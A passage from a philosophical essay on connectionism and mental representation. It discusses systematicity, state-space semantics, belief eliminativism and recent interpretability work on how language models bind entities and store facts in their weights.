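Chalmers's result does not address Fodor and McLaughlin's second objection. A modeller can build a network that represents "Mary loves John" whenever it represents "John loves Mary", but they said the modeller could just as easily build one that pairs "John loves Mary" with a thought about the last of the Mohicans. If human thought is systematic as a matter of law, a theory has to explain why it must be systematic.

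Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. The relevant question is whether a network would become systematic under any normal conditions of development, and he admitted that connectionists had no account of development that could show this. Others replied that classical systems have the same problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one can also program a classical computer to recognise "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", so both sides need further assumptions. This reply removes the supposed advantage of representations with literal parts, but it does not give connectionists an explanation of systematicity.

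The debate then turned to how much a network can generalise. The philosopher Robert Hadley distinguished weak systematicity, the ability to handle new sentences, from strong systematicity, which requires handling "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" was never a subject in training. Chalmers's experiment could show only the weak kind, because with five options for each position and 75 training pairs, each name would have been the subject about 15 times.

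Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *On being systematically connectionist*, claimed to have achieved strong systematicity, but Hadley considered theirs a borderline case at best. Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, argued that standard networks, as researchers then used them, could not achieve it. He also denied that the difference between concatenative and functional composition was the critical issue. He seems to be right about this, because a network's ability to retrieve a constituent is separate from its ability to put that constituent in a new position.

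### Networks that predict the next word

Elman's word-prediction networks did not have to reconstruct their input, as Pollack's did, so they show what happens to the words when the only task is prediction. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a network with 70 hidden units on sentences from a vocabulary of 23 items. At each step, the network received one word and a copy of its own previous hidden pattern, and had to predict the next word. Elman began with 10,000 simple sentences and, over three more stages, raised the share of sentences with relative clauses to 75 per cent, because the network had failed in earlier trials when it got the difficult sentences first.

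After "boys who Mary chases", the trained network predicted a verb that agreed with "boys", even though "Mary" was closer. To find out how, Elman ran a principal component analysis on the hidden patterns. The second component (the direction of second-greatest variance) reflected whether the main subject was singular or plural. In "boy who boys chase chases boy" and the same sentence with "boys" as its first word, the patterns differed along this direction throughout the relative clause and converged after the main verb. The first and third components together separated subject nouns from object nouns. Along the first and eleventh components, the patterns for each relative clause followed the same path as those for the main clause, but slightly shifted, and the size of the shift encoded how deeply the clause was embedded. This code became unreliable after about three levels.

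Elman compared his network to a combination lock, whose open state contains the numbers that opened it only in the sense that they caused it. Similarly, the network has no fixed pattern for "boy", because every hidden pattern depends on the current word and everything before it. The comparison works for words but understates what Elman found about grammar. An open lock does not show what its first number was, but the network's pattern continued to show whether the subject was plural for as long as the task required. Elman followed the patterns without altering them, so his analysis shows that these directions in the patterns carry the information, but not that the network uses them.

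Researchers have since run tests of the second kind on language models, which can track who loves whom even when the names are invented. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied how these models keep facts about different people separate. They used short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that the pattern for each name was roughly the sum of two parts, one for the person and one that served as a tag, and that the matching country had a corresponding tag. When they swapped the tags on the two names without changing the text, the models' answers placed Alice in Thailand and Bob in France.

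These tags show which items belong together, rather than what role each one plays, such as lover or loved. They also work by addition, which failed in the example of John and Mary because both people ended up in one sum. A language model has a separate pattern for each position in the text, so Alice's tag never mixes with Bob's. Its code for a whole passage is partly concatenative, because each name has its own place, but the person and the tag are superposed within that place.

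### From sentences to features

Tensor products show that a pattern can have a recoverable constituent without having a unit for it. FEATHERS could therefore be a constituent of ROBIN even if the hidden layer has no feathers unit. For example, a modeller could pair feathers with the role of covering and red with the role of breast colour, take the tensor product of each pair, and add the products to represent a robin. FEATHERS would then be a functional constituent of the robin pattern, and multiplying the pattern by the role of covering would recover it.

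Rumelhart's network meets only half of van Gelder's condition. Its later weights recover "feathers" from the robin pattern when "has" is on, but it has no procedure that builds the robin pattern from separate patterns for feathers and wings. FEATHERS can therefore be recovered from the network's ROBIN, but it is not a constituent of ROBIN in either of van Gelder's senses.

Systematicity gives no reason to expect a concept to contain its features. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves pointed out that it is a property of grammar and not of vocabulary, since a person can know what "cat" refers to without knowing what "deciduous conifer" refers to. Even if their argument succeeds, it shows only that the thought that robins have feathers has ROBIN and FEATHERS as parts, not that ROBIN has parts of its own.

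## What makes a pattern stand for birds

The robin pattern in Rumelhart's network is not built from patterns for feathers and wings, so its parts cannot explain why it stands for robins. The philosopher Paul Churchland thought a pattern gets its content from its position among the other patterns in the same layer.

### Content from position

In a system of symbols, a long expression gets its meaning from the symbols in it, but something else has to give the simplest symbols their meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents distributed patterns as a promising way around this problem. The similarities among patterns carry information about how the things they stand for are related, whereas the word "robin" is no more like "sparrow" than like "salmon".

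Churchland's version is known as state-space semantics. As Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019) illustrate in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, a concept is a region of activation space, and its prototype is the point or small volume at the centre. A pattern is the prototype for BIRD because it lies near the patterns for robins and sparrows and far from those for trout. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) listed findings that this would explain, such as that people largely agree about which things are similar and that they identify a word faster just after seeing a related one. Some neuroscientists think about the brain this way too. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) wrote that the geometry of the points "defines the nature of the representation".

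Some of Churchland's own illustrations included features. In 1995 he drew a space for faces with three axes, each for a property such as the width of the nose, and added that a realistic space would need at least twenty. In a space like this, a face's coordinates amount to a list of its features. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, pointed out that the traditional bundle of features is a special case of this kind of representation, in which every coordinate is yes or no. If BIRD had a position in a space with an axis for feathers, FEATHERS would be one of its coordinates.

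### The argument about axes

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had been pressing this point against Churchland since 1992. We can set out their argument in four steps.

1. A pattern's content depends on its position in a space.
2. Its position depends on its coordinates along the axes of that space.
3. The coordinates tell us something about birds only if the axes stand for properties, such as size or having feathers.
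4. The axes cannot get their content from positions in a further space, because that space would need meaningful axes too.

Some features must therefore have content that does not come from position in the state space. State-space semantics would then need the kind of basic features it was meant to avoid.

The step from position to coordinates is the easiest to reject, because a pattern's position relative to other patterns doesn't depend on any particular axes. In the two-unit example at the start, the robin's pattern was (0.2, 0.7). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, its coordinates become about (−0.35, 0.64) and the other patterns' coordinates change too, but the robin is still 0.14 from the sparrow and 0.92 from the salmon.

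According to Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Churchland changed his view in 1998. He came to hold that a point's content depends on its position relative to the other contentful points, rather than to the axes, and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment.

The claim that axes must stand for properties is also doubtful for a hidden layer. Fodor and Lepore distinguished semantic spaces, whose axes are properties, from neural spaces, whose axes are neurons. They complained, fairly, that Churchland moved between the two without an argument. In a neural space, a coordinate of 0.7 is only a unit's level of activity, so the space exists whether or not any unit has a meaning.

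But they could still ask why nearness in such a space should count as similarity in meaning, since things are similar only in some respect. If we replace nose width with the owner's weight as a dimension of Churchland's face space, nearness no longer predicts which faces look alike. In a trained network, the task determines which respects matter, so no theorist has to choose them. This answers the question, but it makes similarity depend on the task. Rumelhart's network gave all the plants nearly the same pattern when it was asked what they can do, and different patterns when asked what they are like.

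The most serious weakness is in the first step, Churchland's own claim. In the simplified version of Rumelhart's eight items, every branch of the tree divides evenly. If the robin and the salmon exchange patterns, and the canary and the sunfish do too, all the distances among the eight items stay the same. The distances therefore can't determine which cluster stands for birds and which for fish. Real sets of items are less symmetrical, but even a unique arrangement of points needs some connection to the world to be about birds.

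Churchland's second condition provides this connection, because robins cause one set of patterns and salmon cause another. Fodor and Lepore objected that if a causal connection to red things is enough to make an axis stand for redness, a causal connection to dogs should be enough to make DOG stand for dogs. This would lead back to Fodor's atomism, in which a concept's position plays no part in what it refers to. Position would still explain what the network infers, such as why it treats sparrows like robins, but not what its patterns are about.

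### Comparing networks by their distances

Fodor and Lepore had also asked how anyone could tell whether two people have the same space. If two networks have different numbers of units, their axes can't be the same. Laakso and Cottrell answered that only the distances between activation patterns need to match, and they tested how closely those distances match across networks.

They trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, with one output unit for each colour. Each sample had been measured at different wavelengths of light. In the first experiment they kept 12 measurements per sample and encoded the samples in different ways, which they likened to the sense organs of different species. The "real" coding used 12 numbers between 0 and 1. The "binary" coding wrote each measurement as eight binary digits, which took 96 input units. The "gaussian" coding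 spread each measurement over five units. The "sequential" coding left out the measurements and gave the network only the three digits of the sample's number in the list, which still carried some information because the list was grouped by colour.

After training, Laakso and Cottrell recorded each network's hidden pattern for every sample and calculated the distance between every pair of patterns, 196,251 distances per network. They then correlated one network's distances with another's. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of distances rise and fall exactly in step. Rotating a space, shifting it or changing its overall scale does not change the correlation, and the two networks can have different numbers of hidden units.

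| Networks compared | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Same coding, 3 hidden units, different starting weights | Above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and gaussian codings with one another | Above 0.8 |
| Sequential coding with the other three | Somewhat lower |
| Second experiment: same coding, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Second experiment: real coding with sequential coding | About 0.3 |

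The results for networks of different sizes are strong. The distances between these networks' hidden patterns had an average correlation with the distances between their inputs of only 0.23 for the real coding and 0.33 for the sequential coding, so the networks had not simply copied their inputs.

The results for different "sense organs" are much weaker. The real and gaussian inputs were almost perfectly correlated before training, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Only the sequential coding differed much from the others, and it produced the lowest agreement. Laakso and Cottrell thought that shorter training probably explained the figure of 0.3 in the second experiment. Even so, their data better support the claim that networks arrange inputs alike when they have the same inputs and task than the claim that they do so when they have different senses.

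Agreement also depends on the subject matter. In *Representation in Neural Networks*, Townsend (2023) extended the method to many more networks. The networks that sorted colours developed consistent arrangements that matched human judgements of colour. Those that sorted faces could differ from one another, and their arrangements sometimes reflected artificial relations instead of what people would call facial similarity. BIRD might be like colours or like faces in this respect.

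### People who know different facts

Fodor and Lepore replied that they had asked how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts, whereas the experiment showed that networks with different numbers of units can have similar arrangements. Laakso and Cottrell's networks had all learned the same five categories from the same samples, so no network had information that the others lacked.

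This is the problem of collateral information. In Fodor and Lepore's example, one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's state space has a dimension that the second person's lacks. It seems absurd that they should therefore have different concepts of Nebraska, but state-space semantics offers no obvious way to tell which differences matter. Similarly, someone who learns that birds are more closely related to crocodiles than to bats may move all three in their space, and a child who has never heard of crocodiles cannot have the same arrangement.

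Networks like Rumelhart's behave this way. In Rogers and McClelland's simulation, two dogs had nearly identical patterns only if they had identical properties. Teaching the network a fact true of only one of the dogs would tend to make their patterns less similar.

Comparing only the dimensions that two people share does not solve the problem. Suppose both place rocks at the same point on scales for hardness, colour and weight, but one also has a scale for how alive things are and thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. Fodor and Lepore doubted that these two people have similar concepts of a rock, although they agree on every scale they share.

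A defender of Churchland can accept that people's concepts differ and say that similar concepts are enough. Fodor and Lepore object that similar meanings can be true of different things. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a person in a coma isn't dead. In the same way, a pattern whose content was only similar to BIRD might be true of bats. They also object that people's choices can depend on small differences, since someone who wants a diamond won't be satisfied with a zircon, even though zircons resemble diamonds.

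Shea points out that a measure of similarity also defines identity, as a correlation of 1, even if no two people ever reach it. This shows the view is coherent, but it doesn't explain how a child and an ornithologist can disagree about the same birds. To do so, they need concepts that refer to the same thing even though the arrangements around those concepts differ.

### Clusters as carriers of content

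Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, argued that philosophers should be explicit about what kind of thing in a network carries content. His answer, which he had worked out in his 2003 thesis, is a cluster of patterns. If each unit carried content, a unit that responds to many unrelated things would have to stand for a long and unnatural list of them, and adding one unit to a layer would change the content of every pattern in it. Clusters avoid both problems, and networks with different numbers of units can have the same clusters.

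Shea's main argument starts from the fact that trained networks often classify new items correctly. The new inputs differ from all the training inputs, but their hidden patterns often fall into existing clusters. If this isn't luck, the new items must share some property with the old ones, and the cluster must track that property. Shea contrasts this with the unpublished case of a network that learned to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks and then failed on a new batch. All the original tank photographs were taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to detect the difference in light.

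According to Shea's rule, a pattern in a cluster represents that the current item has the property that the cluster's training items share, that distinguishes them from items in other clusters, and that helps determine the correct output. The rule uses only training items that the network classifies correctly. So if a bat later produces a pattern in the bird cluster, the network has made a mistake about the bat, and the cluster still means "bird" rather than "bird or bat".

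This also gives Shea an answer to the problem of collateral information. Distances among patterns help identify the clusters, but they are not part of what a cluster means. A child and an ornithologist can therefore both have a cluster that represents birds, even if the ornithologist's lies nearer to the cluster for crocodiles. For the same reason, Shea holds that networks can share contents without a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's kind of test. He treats a high score as sufficient if the networks have learned the same task and form clusters.

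Shea's rule, however, doesn't single out BIRD in Rumelhart's network. In the eight-item training set, being a bird, having feathers, having wings and being able to fly always go together, and each of them matters to some output. The cluster could therefore mean "this is a bird", "this has feathers" or several such things at once. Adding a plucked chicken and a feathered hat to the training set could separate these meanings. If the cluster means "this has feathers", it makes no sense to ask whether it represents birds without containing FEATHERS.

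Shea also acknowledges two limits of his proposal. First, the content of hidden clusters depends on the content of the outputs, which the modeller supplies in these networks. Second, a cluster represents a complete claim about the item presented to the network, such as "this is a bird", rather than a concept that can combine with others in a thought like "no bird is a mammal". Shea says his theory does not extend to such concepts.

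### What later layers do with a pattern

Clusters matter to Shea because later layers respond similarly to nearby patterns. But differences of the same size can affect those layers by different amounts. In the earlier example with three hidden units, the robin pattern put "feathers" at 0.94. Lowering either unit 1 or unit 3 by 0.3 moves the pattern the same distance, but the first change lowers "feathers" only to 0.90, while the second lowers it to 0.45. Shea therefore suggests that researchers could draw cluster boundaries partly by how much a difference affects the next layer.

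Some philosophers hold that later processing determines what a pattern represents. Ruth Millikan argues, roughly, that a representation means whatever must be true for the systems that use it to do their job in the normal way. A pattern would then stand for birds if the later layers normally succeed in their task only when the item is a bird.

The distances between patterns can stay the same while a pattern's effects reverse, as happened when every weight into the "feathers" output changed sign. This is one reason to take later use seriously. Fodor and Lepore imagined a group of neurons whose activity makes an animal flee. If the same neurons were part of a larger brain, with the same connections to one another, the same activity might not cause flight or have any function at all. They meant this as an objection to Churchland, but it also supports the view that what an activation pattern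 does depends on what receives it.

The way a network later uses a pattern also doesn't determine, on its own, what the pattern means. If it did, a network that called a bat a bird could not be wrong, because the pattern would mean something that includes bats. Millikan avoids this problem by appealing to what the system is supposed to do, and Shea by appealing to training and to the items that cause the pattern. Both therefore need facts about the network's history, which nobody can determine from its present patterns and weights.

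### The same output from different patterns

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) tested an assumption closely related to the idea that two networks with the same answers must represent the same things. It studied networks that draw a picture, for example of a skull. Each network receives the coordinates of one point at a time and outputs that point's colour, so running it on every point produces the whole image. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the variants they liked. The researchers used gradient descent, the standard method of making many small corrections to the weights, to train another network to produce the same image.

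Each hidden unit also has an activation for every point, so the researchers could draw each unit's activations as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, the units divided the image into sensible components, and changing one weight could open the skull's mouth or close an eye. The units of the trained network produced a jumble of fragments, and changing a weight tended to distort the image. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of organisation "fractured entangled representation". They suspect it also occurs in large models and makes it harder for them to generalise and learn new things.

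The two networks can reasonably be said to represent the same skull in their outputs, but not in their hidden patterns. The Picbreeder network has something that controls the mouth as a whole, and the trained network may have no equivalent. Checking the output at every point of the image would not reveal this difference. Nobody can check every possible input to a network that answers questions about birds, so its behaviour is even weaker evidence of what its hidden patterns represent. The experiment used very small networks and an unusual task, so it does not show how common such differences are, but one clear case is enough to refute the general claim.

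Researchers who compare networks now distinguish representational similarity, which concerns activations, from functional similarity, which concerns outputs, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) does. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed how a good match between activations, measured by distances among patterns, can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes a field with many competing measures and no agreed principles for choosing among them.

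Two networks could therefore give the same answers to every question about robins and sparrows, even if one uses a single direction for feathers in all birds and the other uses a different combination of units for each species. FEATHERS would be a much better candidate for being part of BIRD in the first network than in the second, but a researcher could distinguish the networks only by examining their patterns and weights.

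## Whether a single fact has a place in the weights

A hidden pattern lasts only as long as the input that produces it, so anything a network retains about feathers must be in its weights. In Quillian's tree, the fact that birds have feathers has its own place, since deleting the link from BIRD to "feathers" removes only that fact. This is only partly true of Rumelhart's network. Its "feathers" output has its own weights, so a modeller could permanently switch off that output without affecting any other property. But that would remove feathers from both the robin and the canary, and the weights in the earlier layers are used for every property, so no weight stores only the fact that robins have feathers.

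Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory works like networks of this general kind, then people have no beliefs.

### Beliefs as separate causes

According to Ramsey and colleagues, ordinary psychology treats beliefs as discrete states that have meanings and cause behaviour and other beliefs. On this view, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. The butler says he spent the evening at the hotel and came back on the train, so either belief would be enough to show that he is lying. We assume there is a fact about whether Clouseau used one belief, the other or both. A model like Quillian's allows for this, because a search can use one link without reaching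 another.

The argument applies only to networks that spread each piece of information over many weights and have hidden units with no clear meaning. The modeller must also intend the network as a theory of thinking, not just of how the brain carries out some other program.

Network A was a small example with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit, which gave it 68 weights and 5 biases. Eight inputs encoded the subject of a proposition and the other eight encoded the property, so "dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. The training set contained ten true propositions, such as "fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "fish have legs". Training continued until the network's output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

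The network could not have done this without its hidden layer. "Dogs have legs" and "fish have scales" are true, while "fish have legs" and "dogs have scales" are false. Both pairs contain the same subjects and properties, so in any weighted sum of the inputs, the two true propositions have the same combined total as the two false ones. No threshold can therefore separate the true propositions from the false ones, as with exclusive-or.

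Network A also gave the right answers to two propositions that were not in its training set, accepting "cats have legs" and rejecting "cats have scales". The codes for dogs, cats and fish all overlap equally, so nothing in the inputs made cats more like dogs than like fish. The network probably learned the similarity from the facts that cats and dogs both have fur, paws and fleas, which were in its training set. These two answers are weak evidence against the claim that such networks can only repeat what they have learned.

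Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way, adding "fish have eggs" as a seventeenth proposition. Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and the researchers could not identify any of the differences as the representation of the new proposition.

Ramsey and colleagues argue that every answer depends on many weights and hidden units, and every weight helps with many answers. No part of the network represents "dogs have fur", so it makes no sense to ask whether that proposition played a role in a particular answer. But ordinary psychology assumes that such questions about beliefs do make sense. If these networks are the best models of memory, nothing in the mind is enough like a belief to count as one, and we will conclude that beliefs don't exist, as chemists did with caloric, the fluid they once thought was heat. Ramsey and colleagues took no position on whether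 the networks are good models.

They added that the many possible networks that "know" dogs have fur share nothing that connectionist theory could describe. This now looks too strong, because Laakso and Cottrell found that networks with different weights can arrange their hidden-layer activation patterns in very similar ways, at least when the networks learn the same task.

### What the input codes show

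The input codes allow us to check how far the facts in Network A are really inseparable. A hidden unit's total input is a contribution from the subject plus a contribution from the property plus a bias, so for every hidden unit

total(dogs, fur) = total(cats, fur) + total(dogs, paws) − total(cats, paws)

All four propositions were in the training set. Any change to the weights into a hidden unit that alters its total for "dogs have fur" must therefore alter its total for at least one of the other three. A small change might leave all the answers on the right side of 0.9, but Ramsey and colleagues are right on this point, because no change at this stage can affect only "dogs have fur".

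The code for eggs in "fish have eggs", 11001000, switches on two input units that are off in all of the first 16 propositions. A modeller could add this fact to Network A by changing only the eight weights leading out of these units, so that "fish have eggs" produced the same hidden pattern as "fish have gills". The first 16 answers would not change, and restoring the old weights would delete the fact. Adding this fact therefore does not require the widespread differences that arose between Networks A and B when Ramsey and colleagues trained them.

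The example is limited because the eight weights would also affect the answer to "dogs have eggs", so they would belong to the property more than to the proposition. Someone could also object that a fact with eight dedicated weights is not distributed in the relevant sense.

### Hidden codes, patterns and dispositions

Ramsey and colleagues considered three versions of the objection that their networks store propositions separately after all.

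One objection is that the separate storage may be hard to see. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the system well enough could erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they could not rule out such a hidden code in their networks, and that finding one would mean their argument was "seriously undermined". They thought critics had to show that such a code was likely.

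Another version identifies the belief that dogs have fur with the activation pattern that the proposition produces in the hidden units, which in Network A was (21, 75, 73, 12). Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last, whereas a network has only one such pattern at a time and loses it when the input changes. Most readers, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, although they rarely think about it.

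The last version identifies the belief with the network's disposition to produce that pattern. Dispositions do last, but Ramsey and colleagues objected that they are not separate causes. The same weights underlie all of them, so Clouseau's disposition about the train could not have had an effect while his disposition about the hotel had none.

This reply holds only if there is no hidden code. If someone could split the weights into parts that act separately, different dispositions could depend on different parts, and one part could be active while another was not. The concession therefore weakens two of the three replies.

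### Whether a cause needs a part of its own

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepted that many networks have no separate part for each proposition but denied that this shows anything about which representations are causes. Ramsey and colleagues need the further premise that a representation without a separate part cannot cause anything, but they did not argue for it. Egan compared beliefs with the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a distinct cause of the disease even though its chemical structure may have no distinct role in biochemistry.

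Egan also thought that ordinary psychology includes no claims about how beliefs work inside the head. Children can explain people's behaviour by their beliefs by the age of six, and there is no evidence that they have any view about whether causes need discrete parts. Ordinary psychology would be false only if something much stranger were true, such as that Martians operate most people by remote control.

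This is a good reply to the claim that beliefs would not exist, but it is less helpful with the Clouseau case. Egan suggests that the current activation pattern in the hidden units could explain which beliefs are active. But if one pattern draws on everything the network has stored about both the hotel and the train, it's unclear what would make one belief rather than the other the cause.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, argued against the assumption behind this problem, that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation they encode must be active too. Egan describes their counterexample as a very simple network in which a modeller can add or delete a single representation even though it is distributed.

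*Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (Davies 1991) gives a separate argument. Someone who has the concept BACHELOR can infer that Oscar is unmarried from the fact that he is a bachelor, and can infer the same about Elmer. Davies thought that our ordinary idea of a thinker requires one internal state to explain both inferences. Smolensky's networks have no such state for coffee, because their coffee patterns vary with the context. Davies concluded that if our minds are networks like these, we are not thinkers in the ordinary sense. Egan replied that in ordinary psychology we claim only that both inferences come from mastery of a concept, and leave it to scientists to find out what mastery consists of.

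Even if Egan is right about ordinary psychology, Davies's condition is a useful test of whether a network tacitly knows the general fact that birds have feathers. A table with one entry for the robin and another for the canary fails, because nothing common to the two entries produces the answers. Quillian's tree passes. Rumelhart's network comes close, because the robin and canary patterns are similar and act through the same later weights. A network that used a different combination of units for each species would fail, even if it never gave a wrong answer.

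### Two facts in the same four weights

Facts can share every weight and still be separable, as an invented example shows. Suppose a layer with two units gives robins the pattern (0.6, 0.8) and salmon (0.8, −0.6), and the next layer should respond to robins with (1, 1) and to salmon with (1, −1). For each fact, we multiply every element of the response by every element of the pattern, as in Smolensky's tensor products. We then add the two results to get the weights.

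| Component | Weights into output 1 | Weights into output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Salmon | 0.8, −0.6 | −0.8, 0.6 |
| Sum | 1.4, 0.2 | −0.2, 1.4 |

The network contains only the weights in the last row, and both facts have affected all four. Subtracting the robin component changes every weight. The robin pattern then produces (0, 0), but the salmon pattern still produces exactly (1, −1). The robin component is also inactive whenever the input is salmon, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. This is the kind of causal independence that Ramsey and colleagues thought shared weights made impossible.

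The separation is perfect only because the two patterns are at right angles. Suppose that sparrows have the pattern (0.8, 0.6), which is close to the robin's. Subtracting the robin component changes the sparrow's output from (1.24, 0.68) to (0.28, −0.28), nearly as large a change as the robin's. More generally, if an edit adds a component that reads the pattern k, and changes the output for k by some amount, it changes the output for another pattern j by that amount times

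(k · j) / (k · k)

where the dot means multiplying the two patterns element by element and adding the results. For the robin and the sparrow this is 0.96. Overlap lets a network extend what it learns about robins to sparrows, and it also makes it hard to change what the network knows about robins alone.

We could leave the sparrow's output unchanged by making the edit respond only to a direction at right angles to the sparrow pattern, such as (0.6, −0.8). But the robin pattern has only a small negative component in this direction, −0.28, so the edit has to be much stronger, and the salmon's output then changes 3.4 times as much as the robin's, in the opposite direction. An edit can change one pattern's output and leave all the others exactly as they were only if that pattern is not a weighted sum of the others. Here, with three patterns and two units, each pattern is a weighted sum of the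 other two. A layer of a language model has more units, but it also produces far more patterns.

Knowledge editing methods change a particular fact in a language model. A well-known one, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, adds a single component of this kind to one of the model's weight matrices (tables of the weights between two layers). But a successful edit is weak evidence that the original fact had a place in that matrix. We can change the output for the robin pattern to anything we want by multiplying the difference between the desired and current outputs by the pattern, then adding the result to the weights. This works for any weights, including random ones that store nothing. The edit's side effects on other outputs are more informative, since they depend on how the network's patterns overlap.

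### Splitting the weights of a language model

To show that a network has separate parts, researchers need to find them in its existing weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) aims to split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input.

A table of answers could meet these requirements without explaining how the network works. A researcher could invent a separate component for every input, each giving the right output for that input, and add one more to make the sum correct. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore also required that removing or weakening any combination of the components an input doesn't need leaves the output unchanged. Their training procedure includes an adversary that searches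 for the combination that changes the output most.

The researchers applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split 24 of its weight matrices into components like those in the robin example, each of which reads one direction and writes another. About 10,000 components were in use, but an average position in a text required only 205 of them, or 2.1 per cent. The number in use hardly changed when the researchers allowed between half and four times as many components, which suggests that it reflects something about the model and not just the researchers' choice.

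Many components had recognisable functions. One was active on the word "it", and others on the first characters of emoticons. In the layers that move information between positions in a text, components usually spanned several attention heads, the parallel units that make up these layers. In one of these layers, a pair of components makes the model attend to recent words through several heads at once. Bushnaq and colleagues removed components from one matrix in that layer, and only one of them, a member of this pair, caused a large drop in attention to recent words when removed. A component can therefore have a distinct effect even when it is spread over many parts of the network.

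The model's prediction error shows that the separation is far from complete. The last column gives the share of training computation the original model had used when it performed equally well.

| Components kept | Prediction error | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded components weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
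| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The supposedly unneeded components therefore matter together. An adversary that searches for a damaging combination to weaken can also do much more harm than random weakening. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the divergence between the original and weakened models' predictions, which is 0 if they are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search and 40.2 after 320. They argue that requiring complete resistance may be too strict, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference that would never matter in practice. This seems reasonable, but it means that their components are separate only approximately and for most purposes.

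Single predictions show the same mixture. After the text "< u , v", the model gave ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one component lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046, with much of the probability going to other closing symbols. So these two components had a specific role. Bushnaq and colleagues also found 14 components that predicted ">" correctly with all the others completely removed. But this set failed when the adversary could leave the others partly active.

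Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a component by hand. It was active at the start of emoticons, and they changed the direction it wrote so that the model would complete them as surprised faces, with an "o". The edit worked, with some side effects elsewhere. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, while fine-tuning on only 10 examples did better in the surrounding text but worse on text in general. They say they deliberately picked a favourable case.

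### Choosing between decompositions

The same weights can be split in more than one way. In the robin and salmon example, we could also have made one component from the weights into output 1 and another from the weights into output 2. These components would add up to the same weights, but both would be active for both animals. Nothing in the weights alone makes either split better. The first is simpler to use only because the network's inputs are robin and salmon patterns.

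Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, make this dependence part of their method. They learn a set of features from the activation patterns and pair each feature with one weight component, which is active only when the feature is. To test the components, they gave a language model four text examples on which one component was active and one on which another was, and asked it to find the odd one out. Their components scored 0.62 on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a model nearly forty times the size of the one Bushnaq and colleagues used. Components from Bushnaq and colleagues' method scored 0.20, the score expected from guessing, and the components' activity also overlapped much more (0.44 against 0.03). The comparison covers only one matrix, and Bushnaq and colleagues designed their method for whole models, but it shows that success on a small model does not guarantee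 success on a larger one.

These results bear on the concession by Ramsey and colleagues. They are good evidence that trained weights can contain parts that nobody could see by inspection, that act only on some occasions, and that share all their weights with other parts. Being distributed over shared weights therefore does not imply not being a separate cause. But the parts that Bushnaq and colleagues studied carry out operations, such as closing a bracket or completing an emoticon, whereas a belief has to be about something in particular. A component that wrote "has feathers" whenever it read "bird" would be much closer to the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues had in mind. If it read a direction common to all birds, it would act for both robins and canaries, so it would give the general fact a place in the weights without giving one to the fact that robins have feathers.

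## Whether trained units come to stand for features

Rogers and McClelland said that no hidden unit in Rumelhart's network marks the presence of a property such as feathers. The training procedure doesn't guarantee this, and it was not true of the earlier network that Rumelhart's descends from. Researchers have to check whether each network's units stand for properties, and their answers have differed.

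### Two families with the same shape

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) wanted a network to learn for itself which things are alike. Earlier demonstrations of sensible generalisation had often depended on the experimenter choosing similar patterns for similar things. Hinton drew two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, so each of the 12 people in one had a counterpart in the other. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "mother", and had to switch on the output for the right person, Victoria. Each person had their own input unit, so the inputs did not show who resembled whom.

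Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described the same network in their paper on back-propagation. The 24 person units fed a hidden layer of six units, and the 12 relationship units fed a separate layer of six. Both hidden layers fed a layer of 12 units, which led through another layer of six to the 24 outputs. The trees contain 104 combinations of a person and a relationship that have an answer. They trained the network on 100 of these, in 1,500 passes, and its output was then correct for the other four. A second run from different random weights was correct for three of the four.

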